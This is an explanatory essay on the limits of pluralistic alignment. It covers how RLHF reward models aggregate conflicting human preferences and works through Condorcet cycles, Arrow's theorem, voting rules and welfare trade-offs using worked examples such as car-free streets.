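# The limits of pluralistic alignment: conflicting preferences, harmful preferences and the collective costs of personalisation

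## What pluralistic alignment asks of a model

Pluralistic alignment is an approach to designing artificial intelligence (AI) systems that represent or serve people with different values, instead of fitting one averaged set of values. It is part of AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act according to human intentions and values. Most of the work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a single model answers people in many countries on matters where they disagree. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) introduced much of the field's vocabulary by defining three ways for a model to be pluralistic. It responded to the standard method of training chatbots, which turns many people's judgements into a single score.

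### From many comparisons to one score

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to build InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, in three steps. First, paid labellers wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained an existing language model to imitate them. Next, labellers ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number predicting human approval. Finally, the language model generated answers, the reward model scored them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusted the language model to get higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting behaviour.

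The reward model usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical account of comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

so only the gap between the scores matters. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Take the question whether a city should expand its car-free streets, and suppose that 60 of 100 raters prefer an answer in favour to an answer against. The best fit puts the gap at ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Exactly the same gap would result if all 100 raters leaned mildly towards the first answer and each wavered, picking it six times in ten. Nothing in the formula separates a divided city from a hesitant one.

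This is what critics mean when they say that RLHF treats disagreement as noise. The optimisation step then exaggerates the majority's preference. Under the usual form of the penalty, the best strategy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the reward gap of 0.41 produced by a 60–40 split among people makes the model give the favoured answer about 98% of the time.

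In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's judgement but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's own identity. They proved that, when there is hidden context, the learned scores rank answers by how often, on average, each one is preferred to the alternatives, a voting rule known as the Borda count. They give the example of a hypothetical chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Comparisons record which answer a rater prefers but not how much is at stake for them, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This benefits the majority slightly, but poorer students lose advice they may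 need to afford college.

Annotators often disagree in real comparison data. InstructGPT's labellers, about 40 contractors, agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high for such a complex task. Some of the disagreement is surely ordinary noise. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists time pressure, ambiguity and cultural context among the influences on these judgements, and notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree. The criticism still holds, because the training procedure treats a lapse of attention and a difference in values the same way.

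### Three forms of pluralism

The question about car-free streets comes from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey by Wu and Bodhwani (2026) that uses it to show how the three forms defined by Sorensen and colleagues differ.

**Overton pluralism** means presenting the range of reasonable answers to a contested question. It is named after the Overton window, the political science term for the ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. On the streets question, the survey's three imagined positions are to expand broadly, to expand with exemptions and to keep current access, and an Overton-pluralistic reply covers all three. Someone still has to decide which answers fall inside the window.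 One suggestion is to poll a population, cluster the replies and set a minimum level of support. A badly drawn window produces false balance by presenting a fringe claim alongside a well-supported one. RLHF is compatible with Overton pluralism if the reward favours breadth. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports training even a single small model to cover several perspectives, where an earlier system had needed several models and another to merge their outputs.

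**Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from a perspective, group or value that someone has specified. Formally, the model receives a question x and an attribute a, and its answer must be consistent with a or follow from it. If a steerable model is told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it applies that priority throughout its answer to the streets question. The answer should be judged on how faithfully it reflects the attribute, because an answer that changes with the attribute can still reproduce a stereotype of the group. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes this form as emphasising user sovereignty, with the model as a "steerable container" for values.

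**Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a chosen population gives it. If, hypothetically, 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, a model that faces the question many times should answer in those proportions. This is useful for simulating a population or piloting a survey, but much less useful for a person who wants advice. It is also the form of pluralism that standard training has visibly damaged. Sorensen and colleagues compared pretrained models from three families with their aligned versions, using a personality questionnaire and opinion surveys from countries including the United States and Japan. In almost every case, the pretrained version was closer to the human distribution. The models are old by now, but the direction of the result is what we would expect from the arithmetic of RLHF.

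How well a model represents people depends partly on which population the developer chooses. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case that can be adapted to the streets example. Suppose the centre and the suburbs have equal populations, and 80% of residents in the centre favour expansion, compared with 20% in the suburbs. A model that swaps the two figures still matches the citywide 50–50 split but misrepresents both groups.

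Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a single model may be unable to satisfy all three definitions. For example, a reply that gives equal space to each position on the streets covers the range of views but misstates how many people hold each one. Researchers have also given the three definitions unequal attention. The survey maps 29 studies that state both an objective and a human population to measure it against. Some studies fall under more than one definition, which gives 38 entries: 18 for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and only 4 for Overton.

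### Where personalisation differs

Personalisation means fitting a model's behaviour to one user's stated or inferred preferences. An assistant might infer that one resident cycles to work and another drives a delivery van, and answer the streets question to suit each. This looks like steerable pluralism with the user as the specified perspective, which is how *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies it. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a neighbouring field, for the good reason that personalisation succeeds or fails person by person. A model could predict every resident's preferred answer without representing the disagreement between them. Another could match the exact share of residents who hold each view and still give the van driver an answer that is no use to her.

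An Overton-pluralistic reply also shows both the cyclist and the driver the case for each side, whereas personalised replies might never show either of them the other's case.

### What a preference can mean

All of these methods start from expressed preferences, meaning what people say, rate or choose. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) warned against confusing these with other things a system might align with, and distinguished between instructions, intentions, the preferences a person's behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, interests, and values. For questions about pluralism, the distinction between three of these matters most.

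Suppose the van driver approves an answer that opposes more car-free streets. Her rating captures only her expressed preference, which may differ from both her welfare and her all-things-considered judgement. She might be better off with more car-free streets if less traffic shortened her rounds or eased her asthma. Her all-things-considered judgement includes her moral views, and she may believe that the city owes children safe streets even at some cost to her business.

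Gabriel gives several reasons why the preferences people reveal are a poor guide to what is good for them. People choose things that harm them because they are ignorant, addicted or give little weight to the future. People with few opportunities may adapt by wanting less than they are entitled to, a point he takes from the economist Amartya Sen. Some preferences concern how other people behave, and some are malicious. Better information would remove many mistakes but not malice, because a well-informed and perfectly consistent person can still want to hurt somebody.

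Comparison data blur these distinctions further. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) note that raters choosing between two answers cannot separate what they would like for themselves from what they think is good for the public, or show how strongly they feel. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that applied methods also mistake judgements made under a particular norm for all-things-considered preferences. A labeller who marks the more helpful of two answers has not said which is better overall. The meaning of a rating can also shift easily within a project. When criteria conflicted, the InstructGPT team prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, then asked labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

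### The case for pluralism, and the assumption inside it

The simplest argument for pluralism is that people want different things from AI. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 short texts in which people from 75 countries described how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of them, and no other value appeared in more than a quarter. Respondents also differed on what truthfulness meant, with some wanting sources, some expert opinion and some unpopular views. They disagreed about whether a model should have guardrails and whether it should have a human-like manner. The exact percentages are uncertain, because the respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers writing about 40 words each, and two human coders agreed only moderately on which values a text contained. Even so, no single setting for guardrails can satisfy both the people who want them and the people who reject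 them.

The averaged model also favours some perspectives over others. Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that many language models skew male, white, American, liberal and wealthy, which makes them less useful to everyone else. They add that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation, and that many societies see accepting competing values as good in itself.

The most fundamental reason for pluralistic alignment concerns who has the authority to choose a model's values. Gabriel argues that even someone confident of having found the true moral theory should not simply build it into machines, because people hold a variety of reasonable and conflicting beliefs about value. He thinks the task is to find principles that people can endorse as fair despite those differences, so that some do not impose their views on the rest. I don't think averaging ratings easily answers this concern, because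 the result depends on who happened to do the rating.

Few researchers explicitly argue that every expressed preference has an equal claim on the model, although this might seem to follow if no developer has the authority to rank people's values. Sorensen and colleagues allow for safety restrictions in their definition of a reasonable answer, and an Overton-pluralistic model leaves out unreasonable answers. They would consider barring steering towards some attributes, such as hate speech. They also admit that a model that matches the frequency of opinions in a population will often repeat a common opinion even when it is harmful. Kazeev and Phan (2026) consider pluralism dangerous as the main directive for alignment, but in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* they concede that its leading frameworks accept limits imposed from above. They complain that the field often treats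 those limits as secondary.

The assumption enters mostly through methods. The standard RLHF objective gives a comparison the same weight whether it reflects a moral conviction, a taste for short answers or contempt for a neighbour. According to *MixDPO* (2026), even methods built for pluralism, which model differences in what people prefer, generally assume that everyone's preferences are equally strong or reliable. Weighting comparisons equally also doesn't give people equal influence, because a labeller who rates more answers has more influence and people who weren't hired as labellers have none.

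Giving every expressed preference equal weight leads to three kinds of failure. First, some preferences cannot all be satisfied, and majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A (a Condorcet cycle). Second, some are external preferences, which concern what other people have or do. Satisfying these can mean helping one person harm or control another, so several proposals restrict what a model will adapt to. Third, a model that adapts closely to each user can harm people outside the conversation, and these harms can accumulate until everyone is worse off than with a less accommodating model.

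## Why no single model can satisfy conflicting preferences

Suppose one group accepts only answer A to a prompt and another accepts only answer B. A model that gives answer A with probability p and answer B otherwise satisfies the first group with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, so any gain for one group is an equal loss for the other. At p = 0.5, each group finds half the answers unacceptable. More data or a larger model would not change this, because the limit holds even if the model predicts both groups' preferences perfectly.

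### Direct conflict between groups

Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, turn this kind of conflict into a general argument against looking for one model that matches everyone's morality. They describe each group g by a function M_g(c, a), which equals 1 if the group accepts action a in context c and 0 if it doesn't. For a chatbot, the context is the prompt and the action is the answer. If π(a|c) is the probability that the model gives answer a, then the model achieves "universal moral alignment" when

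$$\pi(a \mid c) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; M_g(c,a) = 1 \text{ for every group } g$$

A model aligns with all groups when every answer it might give is acceptable to every group. Habib and colleagues assume that each group's judgements are consistent, that at least two groups disagree about some answer in some context, and that the model cannot refuse to answer. They conclude that no single model can align with all groups.

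The argument that no single model can satisfy conflicting preferences assumes too little disagreement to support its conclusion. The conclusion holds only where no substantive answer is acceptable to everyone. Two groups can disagree about one answer and both accept another, which the model can then give. Supporters and opponents of car-free streets, for example, might each reject a reply that argues for the opposite side, yet both accept one that sets out the two cases. Overton pluralism can therefore still work when people object to one-sidedness. It helps less when a system has to act. An automated moderator that reviews a cartoon of a religious figure must remove it or leave it up, and cannot offer a balanced summary of the arguments instead.

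Habib and colleagues also claim that combining preferences can produce a model that is misaligned with every group. They imagine N groups and N answers, where each group accepts only its own answer. A model that gives all the answers equally often gives each group an unacceptable one with probability (N − 1)/N, so by their definition it is aligned with none of them.

Their explanation of why a model would spread its answers evenly is weak. They appeal to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which is about when voters can gain by misreporting their preferences and does not imply an even spread. Maximising total approval does not imply one either. The groups' expected approvals add up to 1 whatever mixture of the N answers the model uses, so always giving the first group's answer does just as well. The even spread follows only if the designer also wants to treat the groups alike. The example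 still leaves the designer with an unpleasant choice between a model that sticks to one group's answer and fails every other group, and a model that alternates between answers and fails everybody.

Failing a group because of a single unacceptable answer is a harsh standard, so Habib and colleagues also consider a softer one. Each group now rates answers from 0 to 1 and is satisfied if the model's average rating reaches a threshold τ. It gives its favourite answer 1 and every other answer a low rating ε. Under an even spread, each group's average is ε + (1 − ε)/N, which falls below the threshold when

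$$N > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\tau-\varepsilon}$$

If ε = 0.2 and τ = 0.5, the average rating is 0.6 with two groups, which satisfies both, but only about 0.47 with three, which satisfies none of them. The example assumes there is no compromise answer. If all three groups rated a fourth answer 0.6, the model could always give that answer and satisfy them all.

A developer could instead give each group its own model. That would not satisfy people who care what models tell other people, and it has collective costs.

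### A cycle that no score can represent

People who are willing to compromise can still have preferences that no single ranking fits, as three residents might when they rank the three positions on car-free streets.

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | Expand broadly | Expand with exemptions | Keep current access |
| Van driver | Expand with exemptions | Keep current access | Expand broadly |
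| Shopkeeper | Keep current access | Expand broadly | Expand with exemptions |

Each ranking makes sense. The van driver expects an exemption. The shopkeeper would rather change nothing, but thinks half-closing the street would be worse than closing it fully, because it would put off drivers without attracting pedestrians.

When the options are compared two at a time, each loses to another by two votes to one. The cyclist and the shopkeeper prefer broad expansion to exemptions, the cyclist and the van driver prefer exemptions to current access, and the van driver and the shopkeeper prefer current access to broad expansion. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it.

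A reward model that matched these majorities would have to score broad expansion above exemptions, exemptions above current access, and current access above broad expansion, which no three numbers can do. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses a similar example to show the problem in the Bradley–Terry model. In that model, a two-to-one majority corresponds to a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, so the three gaps around the cycle should add up to about 2.08. But the differences between three scores always sum to zero around a cycle.

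The Bradley–Terry model fits these preferences best by giving all three options the same score, which predicts an even split on every pair. In practice, chance variation in training would probably leave one option slightly ahead. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that RLHF would then bias the language model towards that option, even though nothing in people's preferences makes it better than the others.

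Changing the formula would not remove the conflict. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, if no pair is tied, a score that puts the majority's choice higher in every pair exists exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. This holds whatever the size of the gap between scores. They also show that every longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so it is enough to look for three-way conflicts like the residents'.

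### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s that the trouble is not confined to majority voting. He considered aggregation rules that take each person's ranking of the options and return a collective ranking. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, set out his conditions, which can be put as follows:

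- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The collective ranking is complete and transitive. It covers every pair of options, and if it puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two, and not on where they place C. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
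- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose preference for one option over another always prevails, whatever everyone else wants.

With at least three options and two people, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails on transitivity, as the example of the three residents shows. Conitzer and colleagues note that a similar theorem applies to rules that only pick a winner, so a chatbot still faces the problem even though it needs only one answer, not a full ranking.

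Relaxing one condition, such as the one that allows people to rank the options in any order, can make the rest compatible. If all residents placed the three options on a line from most to least car-free, with exemptions in the middle, and preferred whatever was closer to their favourite, majority preferences could not form a cycle. The shopkeeper breaks this pattern by ranking the middle option last. Some real disagreements may fit the pattern, but a developer cannot require users' views to do so.

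Most voting rules give up independence of irrelevant alternatives. According to Conitzer and colleagues, this is the general lesson of the research that followed Arrow: a rule that combines rankings has to weaken independence if it is to avoid dictators, ruling groups and individuals with vetoes. There are many ways to weaken it, and they can lead to different results. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

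| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The Borda count, which gives two points for each first place and one for each second, elects C with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and then A beats B. A rule called ranked pairs ignores the narrowest majority, A's one-vote win over B, and elects B. Three reasonable rules therefore elect different winners from the same votes, so the result depends on which rule is chosen.

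Arrow's rules also use only the order in which people rank options. If a developer knew how strongly each person felt, on a scale that was comparable between people, it could add up the benefits and choose the option with the largest total. Ordinary comparisons do not record strength of feeling, as the college-application chatbot showed, but collecting a little more data can help. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report that, under some conditions on how preferences are structured, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out how many people of each type a population contains. One comparison from each person is not enough. The developer would still have to decide whether to maximise the total or protect the people who lose most.

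Finally, a model can randomise. Maximal lotteries, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend, choose probabilities for the answers instead of a single winner.

### What RLHF does with disagreement

Developers who use standard RLHF give up independence of irrelevant alternatives, whether or not they mean to. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the usual reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which violates this property. Halpern and colleagues describe the ideal conditions behind this result. The developer must know the true share of people who prefer each answer in every pair, and the reward model must be able to give each answer any score.

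Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrate the consequences with five people choosing a colour. Two of them rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Red wins all five of its comparisons with green and two with blue, for a total of 7. Blue wins three comparisons with each rival, for a total of 6. Green wins only two comparisons, both with blue. The reward model therefore gives red the highest score, although blue is the first choice of three of the five people.

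There is no cycle here. Blue beats both other colours, and scoring blue highest, red next and green lowest would respect every majority. But the Bradley–Terry model fitted to the five rankings scores red about 0.31 above blue, which predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do. Optimisation then makes the error much larger. If all three colours start out equally likely and the penalty strength β is 0.1, as in the earlier streets example, the trained model answers "red" about 95% of the time.

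Adding green changes the winner even though nobody ranks it first. If raters compare only red and blue, blue wins by three to two. Adding green gives red five more wins and blue only three, so red finishes ahead. This failure of independence matters more for a language model than for most elections. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but the answers that raters compare usually come from a model, which may word one idea in many slightly different ways.

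Suppose the model produces two near-identical versions of green. Red's lead over blue grows from one win to three, although no one has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. Someone then has to decide how close two answers must be to count as the same, and the scores depend on that decision.

There is a case for Borda's result, since nobody ranks red last and two of the five rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over those with strong but narrower support, which can be a reasonable way to treat a divided public. Critics reply that it favours bland answers. Both views are moral positions about how to settle disagreement, and developers who use the standard formula adopt one without having to discuss it.

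Many developers take a majority vote among the raters of each pair and train only on the winner, which discards the size of the majority. Halpern and colleagues note that this leads to the Copeland rule instead of Borda. The Copeland rule ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the colour example, blue wins two contests, red one and green none, so blue comes first. Dong and colleagues cite a proof by Xiao and colleagues (2025) that RLHF follows the majority when a single evaluator labels each comparison. Whether a model follows the majority can therefore depend on how a company collects and cleans its labels, which users seldom know. None of these methods removes a cycle. Under the Copeland rule, the three residents' options still tie with one win each.

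A realistic reward model can even violate unanimity by scoring one answer above another that every rater prefers. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this can happen with reward models that score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features. Because such a model must also score answers it has never seen, it cannot set each answer's score separately, and adjusting it to fit one comparison changes its scores for other answers. The weights that best fit the comparisons overall can therefore get a unanimous one wrong. The proof does not show how common such cases are.

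### How likely are cycles?

If cycles were very rare, developers could reasonably ignore them and worry only about which voting rule they were using. Liu and colleagues argue that cycles are close to inevitable once there are enough possible answers. They assume that each labeller has a consistent ranking of n responses and draws it at random, independently of the others. In the simplest version, known as impartial culture, every ranking is equally likely. They prove that, with at least three labellers,

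$$P(\text{at least one cycle}) \geq 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. (Dong and colleagues attribute this to a growing number of annotators, but the theorem is about responses.)

Three labellers ranking three responses can produce 216 combinations of rankings, of which 12, or about 6%, contain a cycle. Ten responses contain 120 different sets of three, so on average between six and seven of those sets will form a cycle, and a hundred responses contain 161,700 sets. Liu and colleagues also get about 6% for three responses by simulating random divisions of a population among the six possible rankings.

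Impartial culture is unrealistic because people do not rank answers at random. A more general version of the result uses the Luce model, which gives each response i a positive weight λᵢ. People tend to rank responses with larger weights higher. The same kind of bound holds if the weights stay within a fixed range, but the constants now depend on that range and on the number of labellers.

Even this version has little bearing on deep moral disagreement. Under the Luce model, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response i to response j is λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ). That is the Bradley–Terry formula with scores equal to ln λ, so a reward model could fit the preferences of a very large population perfectly, with no cycles. The theorem produces cycles because a panel of fixed size has to rank more and more responses, many of them almost equally good, and chance is enough to make its majorities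 inconsistent. Liu and colleagues have a strong result about small panels, but it does not show how often a society divided into lasting camps would have cyclic preferences.

A cycle also matters less if some other answer beats every answer in it. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote. A model could give the fourth answer every time and never go against a majority. But under the same assumptions, such a winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses, n, grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the probability falls in proportion to 1/√n with three labellers, and at a rate approaching 1/n with many.

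There is little evidence about cycles in people's actual preferences. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001) as an example of cyclic preferences in real data, so cycles do occur, but one example doesn't show how common they are. Their frequency in the comparisons that companies use for training is unknown. The Borda problem can arise without cycles, as it does in the colour example.

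### Richer representations and hidden conflicts

Dong and colleagues add that the number of visible conflicts depends partly on the reward model. A reward model usually turns each answer into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, and calculates the answer's score from that list. Two answers with the same representation must therefore get the same score. A coarse representation hides some distinctions that people care about, while a finer one reveals more of them, including some that no score can fit. "Rationalizability" in their paper's title means that one score can explain all the preferences.

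They separate the reward model's avoidable error into two parts:

$$\text{excess loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p)\right]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p \,\|\, \hat p)\right]}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

Here p̄ is the true probability that people prefer one answer to another, p̃ is that probability after averaging over answers with the same representation, and p̂ is the probability the scores predict. D_KL measures how far one probability is from another, and E averages over prompts and pairs of answers. Embedding loss comes from treating different answers as the same. Agreement cost comes from trying to fit inconsistent majorities with one score.

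In the example of the three residents, a representation that records only whether an answer supports expansion can't distinguish broad expansion from expansion with exemptions. One of these proposals loses to current access by two to one and the other wins by two to one, so on average expansion and current access are tied. Equal scores fit that tie, and the agreement cost is zero. The cycle disappears only because the representation omits a difference that matters to all three residents. A finer representation that separates the two proposals brings the cycle back, and the best available scores are still equal. In this case the total error stays the same but moves from embedding loss to agreement cost.

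Dong and colleagues prove that as a representation becomes finer, while keeping all the distinctions of the coarser one, embedding loss tends to fall but a lower bound on the error from cycles rises. They find the same pattern in synthetic data and three real datasets: joke ratings, sushi rankings, and human judgements of chatbot conversations. The total error was often lowest with a representation of intermediate size. They extend the result to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

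The result is easy to over-interpret. A finer representation can always reproduce the scores of a coarser one by ignoring the extra detail, so the lowest achievable total error cannot rise. Where the measured total did rise, the likely cause is imperfect fitting or limited data. A high agreement cost also does not prove that majorities form cycles, since the Bradley–Terry model fits the colour example poorly too. Finally, preferences about jokes and sushi are very different from disagreements about religion or abortion, so the result may not generalise to them.

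The decomposition shows that a better representation cannot resolve a disagreement between people. Improving a reward model should make some conflicts more visible. If a reward model shows few conflicts, its representation may just be too coarse to capture them.

### Acting only on what people share

One reply to all these results is that a system does not need a complete collective ranking. In *Aligned with Whom*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it pursues society's goals and takes account of everyone it affects. They accept that Arrow's theorem rules out a complete set of social preferences. But people may still agree that A is better than both B and C, even if they disagree about the order of B and C. Korinek and Balwit call this shared part a partial ordering and count a system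 as socially aligned if its choices never contradict it.

A ranking limited to what people agree on gives up Arrow's demand for completeness, but it can still guide some choices. Korinek and Balwit expect general agreement that saving lives is good and that active discrimination against minorities is bad. They see human rights as a way to write down such agreements while leaving other choices open. A model that followed only the shared ranking would avoid many of the worst outcomes without settling every moral argument.

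Following only the preferences that everyone shares settles little in the cases people argue about. In the colour example, all five people prefer red to green, so a system that follows the shared ranking would never answer "green" when it could answer "red". But the shared ranking doesn't help it choose between red and blue, which is what the five disagree about. The three residents agree on nothing, because in each of the three comparisons one of them disagrees with the other two. Requiring complete agreement also gives every person a veto over what counts as shared, which is one of the outcomes that Conitzer and colleagues list as a consequence of keeping independence.

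Korinek and Balwit suggest lowering the standard to near-universal agreement, so that a small minority cannot block a widely held view. This makes the ranking more informative, but it can bring cycles back. Suppose ten people rank ten options. The first person ranks them from 1 to 10, the second starts at 2 and puts 1 last, the third starts at 3 and puts 1 and 2 last, and so on. Nine people then prefer option 1 to option 2, nine prefer option 2 to option 3, and so on up to option 10, which nine prefer to option 1. With more people and options, the same pattern can produce a cycle at any level of agreement short of unanimity. Real opinions rarely follow this pattern, and a high threshold prevents cycles when there are only a few options, but a language model can choose among an enormous number of possible answers.

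Korinek and Balwit note that a small community will usually find more to agree on than a nation, and a nation more than humanity as a whole. The users of a chatbot available in many countries therefore tend to agree on less than the users of a tool built for one town or company.

The system must still act when the shared ranking doesn't rank the available options. In some cases people agree that the operator should be free to choose, as they do when companies compete to design products within the law. In others, Korinek and Balwit expect any choice to be contentious and leave governance to settle the conflict and establish a norm. Refusing to answer is also a choice, because if the automated moderator does nothing about the cartoon, the cartoon stays up, as one of the two groups wanted.

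## Rules for settling conflicts and who loses under each

A system that must act when people disagree needs a rule for settling the conflict, and the choice of rule largely determines who loses. Suppose ten colleagues share an assistant that can summarise their meetings with charts and colour (format A) or in plain text (format B). Nine colleagues prefer A by 1 unit of welfare each. The tenth relies on a screen reader, which cannot read the charts, and prefers B by 20 units.

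It helps to measure welfare against a coin flip between the two formats. If the assistant uses A with probability p, each of the nine gets p − 0.5 and the tenth gets 20 × (0.5 − p). The main rules then give these results:

| Rule | How often the assistant uses A | Each of the nine | The tenth colleague | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority choice, or a maximal lottery | 100% | +0.5 | −10 | −5.5 |
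| Random dictatorship | 90% | +0.4 | −8 | −4.4 |
| Best result for the worst-off person (max-min) | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest total with a welfare floor of −0.25 per person | 25% | −0.25 | +5 | +2.75 |
| Highest total | 0% | −0.5 | +10 | +5.5 |

The totals assume that a unit of welfare means the same for everyone, and comparisons between answers cannot show whether it does. If the tenth colleague's preference were worth only 5 of the others' units, always using A would give the highest total, +2. Majority choice and random dictatorship would work the same way in both cases because they ignore how strongly people feel.

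### Majority choice and maximal lotteries

Majority choice requires very little information, because the developer only has to know which answer in each pair more people prefer. But a small benefit to many people can outweigh a disaster for a few, as it does for the tenth colleague. A group outnumbered on every question always loses. And when majorities form a cycle, there is no winner.

Maximal lotteries extend majority choice to cycles by choosing probabilities for the answers. Let M(y, y′) be the share of people who prefer y to y′ minus the share who prefer y′ to y. A lottery p is maximal if, against any other lottery q,

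$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p,\; y' \sim q}\left[M(y,y')\right] \geq 0$$

If one answer comes from the maximal lottery p and another from any rival lottery, people on average prefer the first at least as much as the second. This resembles rock-paper-scissors, where the only safe strategy is to mix the three moves. For the three residents who disagree about car-free streets, the maximal lottery gives each position a third of the time. If one answer beats every other, the lottery always picks it, so the assistant always uses format A.

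When the majorities are unequal, the probabilities are too. In Conitzer and colleagues' example with 23 voters, A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three and C beats A by seven. Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the maximal lottery picks A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C, the Borda winner, with only 1/11.

Like RLHF, this method uses pairwise comparisons, so it needs no new kind of data. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that an existing technique, Nash learning from human feedback, approximates a maximal lottery. The technique trains a model to produce answers that people would prefer to those of a rival model, rather than giving each answer a score. Earlier versions of the model can serve as the rival.

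Halpern and colleagues give an upper bound on how much welfare a maximal lottery can lose. A rule's "distortion" is the best achievable average welfare divided by the average the rule delivers, in the worst case that fits the comparisons. They assume that each person's welfare lies between 0 and 1 and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with precision η, where a higher η means that smaller differences settle a choice. For large η, a maximal lottery has a distortion of at most about η/2, and no rule using only one anonymous comparison from each person does better. Standard RLHF without its drift penalty has a distortion of at least about η. The bound weakens as η rises because decisive choices reveal less about how much people care.

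Maximal lotteries also solve part of the problem of duplicates, because adding an exact copy of an answer does not affect the others. A near-copy can still affect them, however close it is. Maximal lotteries do not help a permanent minority. They mix answers only when no single answer beats the rest, so if 51% of the population share a favourite, it is chosen every time.

### Maximising total welfare

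The obvious way to protect the tenth colleague is to count how much each person gains or loses. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) argues that a single model serving several types of user should maximise their average reward, which amounts to maximising the total.

Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak technical conditions, only a weighted sum of user types' rewards (plus a constant) ranks answers the same way for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons. A comparison depends only on the gap between two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward of one type leaves that type's choices unchanged, but it may change which type is worst off. It cannot change how the weighted sums rank the answers, because it raises every sum by the same amount. The result rules out max-min, which ranks answers by the reward of the worst-off type, and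 Nash welfare, which multiplies people's rewards together. Equal weights are a further choice, which they defend by arguing that counting people unequally would need a strong justification.

Ordinary comparisons don't record how strongly people feel, and Shirali and colleagues also prove that no method can recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons. Knowing more about who gave which answer helps, but only up to a point. If each comparison comes with a second one from the same person, a developer can partly correct direct preference optimisation. With feedback from every type of user on every comparison, the developer can find the right model in the long run, but only by discarding the comparisons on which types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that no training objective that skips the reward model can use those comparisons and still be reliable. To use all the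 data, a developer has to train individual reward models, which costs more. Halpern and colleagues describe other ways to learn how strongly people feel, such as asking them to pick the best of three answers or recording how long they take to choose.

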